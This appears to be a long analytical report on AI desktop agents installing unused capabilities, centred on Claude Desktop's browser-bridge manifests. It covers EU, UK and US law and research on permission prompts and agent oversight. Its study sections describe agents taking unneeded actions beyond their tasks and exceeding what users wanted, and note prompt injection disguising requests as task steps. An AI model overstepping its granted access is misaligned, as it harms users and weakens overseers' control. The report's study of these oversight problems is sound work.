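The regulator replied on 5 May that it had transferred the complaint "in its entirety" to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because Anthropic's privacy policy names an Irish company, Anthropic Ireland Limited, as the controller for people in the European Economic Area. It added that its own ePrivacy powers were "limited to entities established in Malta". Hanff objected eighteen minutes later, arguing that EU law entitles people to an effective remedy and that a regulator does not provide one if it turns away every complaint about a foreign company.

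On 8 May a case officer gave fuller reasons. The ePrivacy Directive does not say how far each national authority's powers reach, so the officer turned to a document that the EDPB (2022) had written for internal use in June 2021, after several national decisions showed that authorities disagreed on the point, and released a year later. As the officer quotes it, an authority can enforce Article 5(3) in any of these situations:

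- The company responsible has an establishment in the authority's country.
- The processing takes place in the context of the activities of such an establishment, even if a company elsewhere in the EU is solely responsible for it.
- National law provides some other ground.

The officer decided that none of these applied to Anthropic in Malta and advised Hanff to take the ePrivacy part to Ireland himself. This advice is hard to reconcile with the first letter, which said Malta had already sent everything. Hanff thinks the transfer covered only the data protection part. If he is right, the Irish regulator may not have the storage complaint.

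Hanff goes too far in concluding that people in Malta have no ePrivacy remedy against any foreign company. Under the EDPB's criteria, the Irish regulator can act against a company with an establishment in Ireland. Hanff expects it to refuse because it told him several years ago that it would not investigate ePrivacy complaints from people outside Ireland. One old refusal is weak evidence of current practice. But if the Irish regulator still takes that view, it would decline a complaint from a user in Malta, and the Maltese regulator would decline the same complaint because the company is in Ireland.

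Hanff also objects that the Maltese regulations mention only personal data, whereas the CJEU held in *Planet49* that Article 5(3) protects any information. The Maltese wording closely follows the directive's own clause on scope, so it is probably not where Malta went wrong. Hanff could also have argued from the Maltese clause, which refers to communications services on networks in Malta and does not mention where a company has its offices. His Mac was presumably connected to such a network, and a regulator that wanted to act might have treated that connection as the other ground that the EDPB allows.

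He planned next to complain to the European Commission and ask it to take Malta to court for implementing the directive badly. He had been involved in a similar campaign before. In 2007 and 2008 the British telecoms company BT secretly tested Phorm, an advertising system that analysed its customers' web traffic. The Commission opened proceedings against the United Kingdom in April 2009 and referred the case to the CJEU in September 2010, and the UK eventually changed its law. The Commission can choose whether to bring such cases, although Hanff writes that it is obliged to act. A case against Malta would not decide his complaint about Anthropic.

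By early December 2026 the Irish regulator had not announced a decision on that complaint, and the wait could be long. In September, the Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) reported on a penalty arising from complaints that dated back to 2018. According to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, the regulator concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority in 2025, 43% more than the year before. New cases of all kinds rose 45% that year, to 16,160.

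The regulator can move much faster when it negotiates. On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had given up plans to train AI models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools. It secured these commitments before the training took place, without waiting for harm. However, the statement is about training on personal data and does not mention Hanff's complaint, Chrome's model or components that nobody has used.

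### Why several regulators can act, or none

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" arrangement, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one regulator, usually in the country of its European headquarters. Woods (2021), a professor of internet law, describes the concern that several of the largest companies have settled in the same small member state, which leaves its regulator responsible for much of the industry.

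The ePrivacy Directive has no equivalent of the GDPR's one-stop shop. Each country writes its own implementing law and decides who enforces it. The CJEU addressed the difference in *Facebook Ireland Limited and Others v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2021), which began when the Belgian privacy authority sued Facebook over its tracking of people in Belgium. The court mainly considered when an authority other than the lead authority may go to court under the GDPR, and allowed this in limited circumstances. On cookies, it cited an EDPB opinion that storing and reading data on a device falls under the ePrivacy Directive and outside the one-stop shop.

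Hanff and the Maltese officer both cite this judgment. The officer used it to explain that Ireland does not automatically lead on ePrivacy. Hanff replied that he had never claimed otherwise, and that Malta must act for people in Malta because there is no lead authority. The judgment doesn't settle their dispute, because it leaves open which national authority must act when a company has no local establishment.

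In December 2020 the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, used the same rules to fine Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million for placing advertising cookies on visitors' computers without consent. The Amazon company was in Luxembourg, and Google argued that the Irish regulator should lead, but the CNIL based its powers on each group's French establishment. France's highest administrative court upheld both decisions in 2022. In December 2022 the CNIL fined Apple €8 million because the App Store had read identifiers on iPhones for advertising without asking first. The rules therefore apply to a device maker's own software as well as to websites.

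The CNIL did not have to prove that anyone had lost money or that a criminal had obtained their data. But all of these cases concerned advertising, and it is uncertain whether the CNIL would pursue a case over an idle 411-byte file.

The CNIL could probably claim power over Anthropic if the Paris office that Anthropic announced in November 2025 promotes Claude in France. Someone in Lyon with the same seven manifests on their Mac may therefore have a regulator willing to hear the complaint, while Hanff does not. A French complaint about Chrome's model would be even simpler, because the CNIL has already established its power over Google.

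### The FTC's case against Zoom

American federal law has no general rule about storing files on people's devices, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It acted on both grounds against the videoconferencing company Zoom, which had installed a component without telling users.

The case began with a safeguard that Apple added to its Safari browser to stop web pages from opening other applications without the user's agreement. People who clicked a link to a Zoom meeting now saw the question "Do you want to allow this page to open 'zoom.us'?" and had to choose Allow or Cancel.

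To avoid the extra click, Zoom released an update for Macs on 1 July 2018 that installed a small web server called ZoomOpener, according to the FTC's *Complaint*. The server ran in the background, and when it received a request to join a meeting, it opened Zoom directly, so Safari never displayed its question. Zoom then joined the user to the meeting and, unless the user had changed the default video settings, turned on the webcam. The release notes for the update listed only "Minor bug fixes".

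The FTC described how a stranger could exploit this by embedding a Zoom meeting in an innocent-looking web page and emailing people a link to it. Anyone who clicked would join the meeting with their camera on, and leaving the page would not end the call. ZoomOpener also downloaded updates without properly checking where they came from, which might have let an attacker run code on some users' computers. Another flaw let an attacker lock up a Mac by sending it endless invalid requests.

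Deleting Zoom did not remove the server. If the user later clicked a meeting link or visited a page with an embedded meeting, ZoomOpener reinstalled the application and joined the meeting without asking. The security flaws therefore remained on the computers of people who thought they had removed Zoom. More than 3.8 million people in the United States had the server. After a researcher made the server public in July 2019, Zoom released an update to remove it, and a day later Apple deleted it from Macs with a silent update.

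Three of the FTC's five counts concerned Zoom's claims about encryption and the storage of recordings. The other two concerned ZoomOpener:

- **Unfairness.** Zoom had installed the server without adequate notice or consent to get around another company's safeguard, and had put nothing in the safeguard's place. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.
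- **Deception.** Zoom had told users that the update fixed minor bugs. It had not adequately disclosed that the update would install a web server, bypass the safeguard and leave the server behind after users deleted the application.

Zoom settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the commissioners approved the settlement 3–2 in January 2021. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Zoom must review each software update before release to see whether it is designed to bypass a security feature of a browser or operating system. Zoom may release such an update only if the bypass creates no material risk to users' information or if the company adds protection that offsets the risk. An outside assessor must examine Zoom's security programme every two years for twenty years.

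Zoom paid nothing under the settlement. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, objecting in the FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020) that the settlement gave no help to affected users or to the small businesses that had believed Zoom's promises. The majority answered that the order protected people immediately and let the agency seek large penalties if Zoom broke it, whereas the remedies Chopra wanted would probably have required years of litigation.

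### Whether a claim needs actual data collection

The case counts against Darrow's argument, made in defence of Claude Desktop, that "A viable legal claim requires evidence of active data collection". The FTC brought both ZoomOpener counts without showing that anyone had used the server to spy on a user. ZwillGen, a law firm, observed that the agency alleged no tangible harm such as a data breach, and Kelley Drye's *Zoom Agrees to Settle FTC’s Data Security Charges* notes that the complaint describes no actual breach. A likely injury was enough for the FTC to proceed, but Zoom settled, so no court tested the agency's theory.

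Still, the FTC might not win a similar case against Anthropic. ZoomOpener was always running, and any website could reach it. Claude Desktop's manifests do nothing until a permitted extension is installed, so a substantial injury is much less likely. Anthropic also did not bypass a safeguard as Zoom did, since Chrome still displays its warning when the user installs the extension. A leftover manifest cannot reinstall Claude Desktop either.

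A deception claim might fit better, because Anthropic's documentation excluded Brave and several other browsers while Claude Desktop was writing manifests for them. A reader could reasonably have inferred that those browsers were unaffected. The FTC would have to show that this impression mattered to people's decisions. In Zoom's case, it could quote one customer who had cancelled a subscription over the server and another who refused to use the company's software again.

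Darrow's argument is stronger for private lawsuits. In *Thele v. Google*, users complained that Google had turned on its Gemini assistant by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, where it could have read sensitive messages. A federal court in California dismissed the case in July 2026. Wen, whose law firm defends companies in such suits, explains that the users had not identified any data that Gemini had accessed. They therefore lacked standing, which requires a person suing in federal court to have suffered a concrete injury. The court also refused to consider an order against future harm, partly because the users could switch the feature off.

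The judge gave the users leave to amend their complaint and try again (Mealey's, *AI Privacy Suit Against Google Dismissed For Lack Of Alleged Specific Harm*, 2026). A month earlier, another California judge had let Chrome users proceed with wiretapping and computer-access claims over data they said Google had collected (Mealey's, *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google*, 2026). Someone who sued over an idle manifest would be in much the same position as the users in *Thele*, except that Claude Desktop offered no obvious switch.

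Chrome's 4 GB model could cause a different kind of injury, because it uses storage and bandwidth that people pay for. In 2025 a jury in a California state court ordered Google to pay more than $314 million for using Android owners' mobile data while their phones were idle. A claim about Chrome's model would be weaker, since Chrome is supposed to wait for an unmetered connection before downloading it. Still, a plaintiff could measure the loss, which is hardly possible with seven files of a few hundred bytes.

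### The Cyber Resilience Act

Much like the security argument for least privilege, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act concerns how companies design products, and it applies whether or not users have consented or an attack has happened. It covers hardware and software placed on the EU market that can connect to a device or network. Its duties would cover Claude Desktop and Chrome whether or not they count as AI systems under the separate AI Act.

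A manufacturer must assess the security risks of its product and, where the assessment shows it to be relevant, meet a list of requirements. Several of them bear on dormant capabilities:

- The product must have a secure configuration by default.
- Its design must limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces.
- It must protect against unauthorised access.
- Users must be able to remove all their data and settings easily and permanently.

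A native messaging host is plausibly an external interface, since it accepts messages from another company's program. Under the requirement to limit attack surfaces, Anthropic would have to explain why a user with no extension needs the interface, and why anyone needs it in seven browsers. Under the duty on removal, a regulator could also treat manifests that remain after the application is removed as settings that the uninstaller should delete.

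However, the Act does not ban unused features. Its "secure by default" requirement lets some features start switched on, and what it requires depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. Anthropic could argue, largely correctly, that the manifest adds very little risk until the user installs an extension. It would have to explain this in the product's technical documentation, which the authorities can demand to see. Even that would be an improvement on April 2026, when nobody outside the company knew why Claude Desktop wrote the files.

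The Act is more relevant to what websites can do with Chrome's model than to the download, because a 4 GB file that no program can call adds little attack surface compared with an interface open to every website with an encrypted connection. The Act also lists browsers and password managers as important products, so their manufacturers must meet stricter rules for proving compliance.

These duties do not yet apply in the spring of 2026. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its main requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are covered only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them. An application that gains new features every few weeks will probably meet that condition soon, but a security update alone normally would not count.

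One duty already in force, since 11 September 2026, requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours of learning about them. Anthropic would have to tell the authorities if criminals began using Claude Desktop's bridge, but it has no duty to report the bridge before then.

National market surveillance authorities will enforce the Act. They can order a company to fix or withdraw a product, and fines for breaching the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches that harm or may harm consumers. An individual has no right to a decision like the one Hanff sought in Malta, though anyone can send evidence to an authority.

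### The UK's device-storage rules

The United Kingdom kept its version of Article 5(3) after leaving the EU, in the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rule, and most of the changes took effect in February 2026, shortly before Hanff published his audit. Storing information on a user's device still requires consent or an exception. The new text makes clear that a company is also responsible for storage it instigates, so Anthropic could not avoid the rule by saying the user's Mac created the manifest.

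Parliament added exceptions for gathering statistics about how people use a service, adapting a website's appearance to the user's preferences and locating someone who has called for emergency help. None of them covers a native messaging manifest or an AI model.

The UK exception for strictly necessary storage is more useful to vendors. It requires the user to have requested the service but, unlike the EU directive, does not say "explicitly". Anthropic could therefore argue a little more easily that a person who downloads Claude Desktop has requested all its functions, including browser control. It would still have to show that the manifest is strictly necessary, which is no easier than under EU law.

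The Act also gives examples of strictly necessary storage, including storage used to prevent or detect fraud in connection with the service the user requested. Google could cite this example to justify storage for Chrome's scam detection. But a fake shop defrauds people through its own website, and a court might decide that this is not fraud in connection with the browser.

The 2025 Act changed enforcement more than it changed the rule. Previously, the regulator could fine a company for unlawful storage only if the breach was serious and likely to cause substantial damage or distress, which an idle file would hardly ever do. The maximum fine was £500,000. The Act applied the data protection system instead, which allows fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The regulator no longer has to prove likely damage to impose a fine, though it must still consider how serious the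 breach was. People seeking compensation must show that they suffered damage.

### Computer-misuse offences

In the formal demand he printed in That Privacy Guy, Hanff also accused Anthropic of a crime under Article 337C of Malta's Criminal Code, which he says makes it an offence to install, alter or erase data or software without authorisation. He threatened criminal and civil complaints.

Computer misuse laws mainly target people who break into other people's computers. Someone who hijacked a permitted extension and used the bridge to read files would almost certainly commit an offence. Anthropic's position is different because the user chose to install and run Claude Desktop, and macOS allows ordinary applications to write files in the user's own folders. The dispute is about how much that permission covered.

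The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires consent to access "of the kind in question". Consent to install a chat application may not extend to every change the application could make, so Hanff's argument is possible under this wording. But the prosecution must also prove that the person knew the access was unauthorised. Anthropic could answer that Google's instructions specify where developers should write manifests and that 1Password had long written them for browsers that were not installed. Even a jury that thought the practice rude might doubt that anyone at Anthropic believed it was unlawful.

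American law is narrower on this point. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access to a computer when they enter areas that are closed to them, and that using permitted access for a bad purpose is not enough. It is hard to call a folder closed when the operating system leaves it open to the application. Other offences in the same statute require damage, meaning impairment of data or a system. People who sue under the statute usually have to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

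The EU's directive on attacks against information systems sets minimum standards for national criminal law. It covers access that breaches a security measure, and intentional acts such as deleting, damaging or altering data. Claude Desktop added files without breaching a security measure. Article 337C, as Hanff describes it, also covers installing software. That makes it the most promising of these laws for him, but the word "authorisation" causes the same difficulty.

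His demand of 21 April also strengthens the criminal case over the writes that came after it. But he kept Claude Desktop installed, and Anthropic may have had no way to stop the writes on his Mac without changing the application for everyone. An explicit refusal in the software would be much clearer evidence that the company lacked permission. If a user switched off On-device AI and Chrome downloaded the model anyway, Google could not plausibly claim to have had permission.

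There is also a reason to read these offences narrowly. Most people do not know what an installer puts on their disk, so if every unexpected component were unauthorised in the criminal sense, ordinary developers would risk prosecution over helper programs and update services that nobody minds. Regulators can instead order the company to remove an undisclosed manifest, which is what Hanff asked for.

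### The laws compared

| Law | What triggers it | Is dormancy a defence? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ePrivacy Directive, Article 5(3) | Storing or reading information on a user's device without consent or an exemption | No | National authorities, within the limits of their own law; users in national courts |
| GDPR | Processing personal data | Usually, while the component processes none | The lead authority together with other national authorities; individuals in court |
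| FTC Act | A deceptive practice, or one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury | Not automatically, but an idle component may be unlikely to injure anyone | The FTC |
| US privacy law in private federal suits | A breach of the particular statute, plus a concrete injury | Usually | The people affected |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Placing a product on the EU market; main duties from 11 December 2027 | No, though low risk can justify a design | Market surveillance authorities; consumer organisations through collective actions |
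| UK Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations | Storing or reading information on a user's device without consent or an exception | No | The UK data protection regulator; people who suffer damage |
| Computer-misuse laws | Unauthorised access or interference, with the required knowledge or intent | Not by itself; permission to install the application is the likelier defence | Police and prosecutors; in the US, also victims with a large enough loss |

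## Whether people choose better at installation or at first use

A vendor that asks for consent has to choose when to ask. Hanff wants Claude Desktop to ask when it first starts, and again when an extension first connects to the bridge. The usual objection is that people who see more prompts pay less attention to each one. Since 2011, researchers have studied how people answer permission prompts on phones, and more recently they have studied how people answer prompts from AI agents.

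A choice about access can be good because it matches what the person wants when the access happens, or because it blocks access their task does not need. The same permission prompt may lead to choices that are good in one sense and bad in the other.

### Four moments for asking

Suppose that Example Assistant, the imaginary application from earlier, wants a link to Chrome. It could ask at any of four moments.

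| When it asks | What the person knows | What a refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| At installation | That they want the application. They have not used it yet and may have no plans for the browser feature. | Nothing yet if the feature is optional; the whole application if it is not |
| When the user turns the feature on | What the feature is for, but not which sites or data it will reach | The feature |
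| At first use | The task in hand, and often why it needs the browser | A delay, or the task |
| At every use | The exact action, if the prompt describes it clearly | One action, unless the task depends on it |

People know more when they are asked at first use than at installation, but they also find it harder to refuse because they have started something they want to finish. Their answer usually applies to later uses too, so they are still deciding about future uses, based on one example. Asking every time avoids this but produces far more prompts.

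### Permission prompts on phones

Up to version 5.1, Android asked for permissions at installation. It listed everything the application requested access to, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel.

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether people read and understood this list. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a coffee shop as they installed applications on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed something. Of the 24 people with usable observations, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but ignored it, and ten had never noticed it. The observed group was small, but the proportion who looked was close to the survey figure.

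The survey also included three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. Only 8 of 302 people answered all three correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of all answers were at least partly right. The wording of the permissions also misled people. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an application charge their credit card as knew it allowed calls.

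The list did help some people. A fifth of the observed group could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. But three of the ten who ignored the list said they used to read it. About 90% of applications showed such a warning, so even one prompt per installation may have been enough to tire people of reading them.

Android 6.0 moved permission requests for sensitive data, such as location and contacts, from installation to the first time an application tries to use the data. Apple's iOS also asks at first use. Both systems then apply the user's answer to later requests.

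In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) measured how well a first answer predicts later wishes. They gave 131 people a modified version of Android and collected data for an average of 32 days each. From time to time, the phone notified the person that an application had just accessed some data and asked whether they would have allowed it. The researchers calculated that asking at first use would have matched people's wishes 84% of the time, compared with only 25% for granting everything at installation.

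These are stated preferences, although the phones collected them during everyday use. The questions were about access that had already happened, so participants lost nothing by refusing. People might refuse less often if refusing meant losing a map or a photo upload.

First answers go wrong mainly because circumstances change. Someone might share their location to use a map, then object when the same application later collects it for advertising. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), the group's earlier field study, found that people's decisions depended strongly on whether they were using the application at the time. It also found that first answers failed to match people's expectations more than half the time, a much higher rate than in the 2017 study. The 2017 study deserves more weight on this point because it was designed to measure first-use prompts on a large scale.

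Asking people about every permission request was never practical on a phone. Wijesekera and colleagues calculated from the 2015 data that if people decided even a tenth of requests, they would see a prompt about every three minutes.

The phone studies suggest that people choose better at first use, but they do not show that a well-designed question at installation would work worse. Android's old permission list was long and technical, and users who refused it had to give up the application. Hanff's proposed question at first launch would cover one feature, and users could skip it and keep using Claude Desktop.

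### What people allow an agent to do

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues argue that neither phone design suits agents well. A prompt at installation requires the vendor to know in advance what the software will need, but an agent works this out during the task. A task may also need many pieces of data, and asking about each one defeats the purpose of handing the task over.

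In one study, 205 people trained an imaginary assistant. For requests such as booking a flight, they chose the data they thought the assistant needed, then decided whether to share it always, share it this time, refuse it this time or never share it. A quarter of the 20 permission questions included data that the task did not require. The study therefore measured stated preferences and, to some extent, comprehension.

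Understanding what the assistant needed made a large difference. People refused to share a piece of data 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary, but shared it about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the assistant needed it. Nearly all participants (97%) shared something unnecessary at least once. Every permission question included a warning, which most real prompts lack, that the assistant or its tools might ask for too much.

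Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured behaviour in a simulation where 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond those tasks.

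One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions a model had flagged, which included all seven unneeded ones. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The group with advance rules blocked about 40% of the unneeded actions, compared with 54% in the group with automated review and 60% in the group that decided everything. Only the difference between 40% and 60% was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules fell short mostly because people put off decisions, not because they made bad ones early. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unneeded actions they were asked about. The 16 "never" rules stopped 31 unneeded actions but also 11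 that the tasks required.

Some people also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In 56 cases, participants were asked to approve an unneeded action that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. They may have sensibly changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have been swayed by being in the middle of a task. If a good choice is one that matches the person's wishes at the time, all 24 approvals may have been good. Judged by what the tasks needed, they were all mistakes.

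Yan compared complete designs, so the results do not show why people with advance rules approved more at the prompt. Participants also had no real money or messages at risk. Still, all three groups reported feeling about equally in control, so a vendor cannot judge its prompts by asking whether users feel in control.

### Attention as prompts pile up

The largest figures on real use come from Anthropic. For more than a year after its release, Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, while *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't by themselves show carelessness, since most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

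Anthropic also commissioned a more direct test of attention. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for people who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published this result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it did not, people who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Even so, 17% is a poor result for people who had seen few prompts.

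Developers describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

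About three-quarters of them also said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. People can only take more care with an unusual request if they notice that it is unusual, which may explain why most testers in Anthropic's experiment still approved an unexpected and dangerous command that appeared in an ordinary prompt.

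Many users eventually stop answering prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests they have moved from approving each action to watching and intervening.

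That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections, or to stop Claude when it was slow or doing too much. Someone who steers a coding task well can still miss a harmful command, or the command may finish before they can interrupt it.

Prompts at every use therefore tend to turn into standing permissions. According to Anthropic, by August 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either switched the prompts off at some point or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the action would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it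 runs whatever code the file contains. The reports cannot show how often automatic approval leads to trouble, because people rarely write a report when nothing goes wrong.

People may be more willing to grant lasting permissions when those permissions are narrow. Li, Khabra and colleagues built a system that offers lasting permissions with limits, such as letting an agent search only one folder. In their small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people tried it alongside ordinary prompts. They chose the limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose lasting permission for a whole tool with the ordinary prompts, and 15 of them preferred the new system.

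### Asking about a capability nobody has used

People find it hard to answer a question about a dormant capability early because they have nothing to picture. Someone who has just installed Example Assistant would have to imagine it acting in their browser, on sites where they are signed in, before they have given it a task. The Android users in the 2011 survey struggled with much simpler abilities. Fewer than half could say exactly what an application could do with permission to read their calendar.

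If a feature is optional and the application offers it again when a task needs it, a person who does not understand the question at installation can refuse and lose almost nothing. Agreeing at installation is riskier, because the vendor may rely on that consent much later for a use the person never imagined.

At first use, the person has a concrete task, but the agent may have chosen the step that requires access. Someone who presses a record button knows why the application needs the microphone, but someone who asked for help with a refund and is then asked to connect their browser has to decide whether the agent's plan makes sense. Two-thirds of the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. This caution protects them only from requests that look out of place, and participants in Wu and colleagues' study mostly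 shared unneeded data when they believed the agent needed it. An attacker using prompt injection would try to make the request look like part of the task.

An agent can also need the capability for the first time when nobody is at the computer. If a task runs overnight, the agent must either wait until morning for the user's decision or rely on one made earlier.

Relying on an earlier answer means judging what it covered, which is difficult even for software designed to do it. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's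 history. A year-old approval of "browser integration" is at least as vague as that request.

### A prompt at the first connection

Hanff proposes in That Privacy Guy prompting users the first time each extension calls the Claude bridge, even if they installed the extension themselves. He calls this the moment of activation, though it is first use.

The phone studies support him on timing. By first use, the person has installed the extension and probably has some idea of what it is for, and only people who install it see the question. The objection about prompt fatigue is weak if it is only about the number of prompts. The manifest permits three extensions, so even someone who installed them all in one browser would see three prompts. Anthropic says a developer using Claude Code could face dozens or hundreds a day.

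The objection is stronger when it concerns where the prompt appears. A connection prompt that looks like an agent's routine requests, and arrives after 50 of them, may get no more attention than the dangerous command did in Anthropic's experiment. The vendor would need to make the prompt look different and explain in plain words that the extension will be able to start a program outside the browser. Some evidence suggests that the kind of question matters. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap does not show that they were checking for danger.

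The timing of the prompt would also depend on how the vendor writes the extension. An extension can call the bridge as soon as the browser starts, before the user has asked for anything, and the user would then have little more context than at installation. To avoid this, the vendor would have to delay the connection until a task needs it, as Claude Code already does with its own browser link.

The user's first answer also should not cover everything the agent later does through the bridge. The 84% agreement on phones was for applications asking for fixed kinds of data, such as location or call history. A browser bridge can be used for almost any task, so the first answer would probably predict later wishes less well. Accepting the connection prompt could open the bridge, with separate prompts for sensitive sites or actions, provided these are rare enough that people read them.

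A prompt at the first connection does not resolve the legal objection if the manifest is already on the disk. The vendor can resolve it by writing the manifest only after the user agrees, so that one prompt covers both storage and first use. None of these studies tested such a prompt for a browser bridge. A vendor could compare this prompt with a question at first launch by checking, a month later, how many users in each group know the link exists and still want it.

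## How human oversight can cover capabilities nobody has used

Hanff's proposed prompt would tell people about the Claude bridge the first time an extension calls it. Most ways of supervising software also depend on the software being used. Logs record what a program did, alerts go off when it does something suspicious, and approval prompts appear when it is about to act. A capability that has never run has triggered none of these, so someone who checks only the records of use can't tell whether the laptop holds seven manifests or none.

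The first record of use may also come too late. A person who presses a button to fill in a form knows they are using the feature, but an agent can make the first use by itself, as one step in a plan. Constantin reports that Claude Cowork detects when a request needs the web and then opens its own browser. That browser appears in a side panel, but an agent could start using a link with no window of its own in the middle of a task, and the user might learn of it only from the log afterwards. Software that looks for unusual behaviour would be of limited help, because there are no earlier uses to compare with the first.

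But installation leaves evidence. Claude Desktop recorded each round of manifest writing in its own log, weeks before Hanff looked. People can therefore oversee changes in what an agent can reach, as well as what it does.

### Ability and access

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, offer useful terms for this. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world, such as an internet connection, and distinguish three kinds of capability:

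- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do if it had whatever access it needed.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now, with the access it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with further access that it could obtain from its present position.

For example, a language model may be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself. If it can browse the web, it can find a calculator, so adding them is among its reachable capabilities.

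On Hanff's Mac, Claude had the general ability to operate a browser, but it could not operate Chrome through the bridge without an extension. Writing the manifest removed one of the steps needed to use the bridge without changing either fact. The main remaining step was installing an extension. An agent might get past that step just by asking the user to click, as Claude Code does when it opens the extension's installation page.

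This explains part of the disagreement between Hanff and Darrow. Darrow is right about what the bridge could do when Hanff found it, but Hanff is worried about what it could do after another step or two, and an overseer needs to know both.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend that auditors examine any proposed change to a system's affordances. They were writing about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, and a full audit of every 411-byte file would be far out of proportion, but someone could at least record the change. They also argue that a system needs more scrutiny as its abilities and access grow. A browser link that an employer approved for a weak model may therefore deserve another review when a much better model starts using it, even if nothing on the laptop has changed.

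*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers what outsiders should be able to find out about agents in use. Two of its three measures, real-time monitoring and activity logs, record what an agent does. The third is an identifier that the company running the agent attaches to some of the agent's outputs, such as a request to a bank. The identifier can carry an "agent card", which might list the tools the agent can access, its permissions and its intended scope.

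A card of this kind could list a tool the agent has never used. But if the card is attached only to the agent's outputs, a bank would see it when the agent contacted the bank, while the laptop's owner might never see it. Chan and colleagues also focus on agents that companies run as a service, whose inputs and outputs the company can already see. A manifest on somebody's disk doesn't appear in those inputs or outputs until an extension calls the helper. To cover dormant capabilities, the card would have to be available on the device before the agent did anything.

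### Whether Article 14 covers unused functions

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight, but it does not apply yet. An amending law, available on EUR-Lex, postponed it in July 2026. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI systems in certain sensitive areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

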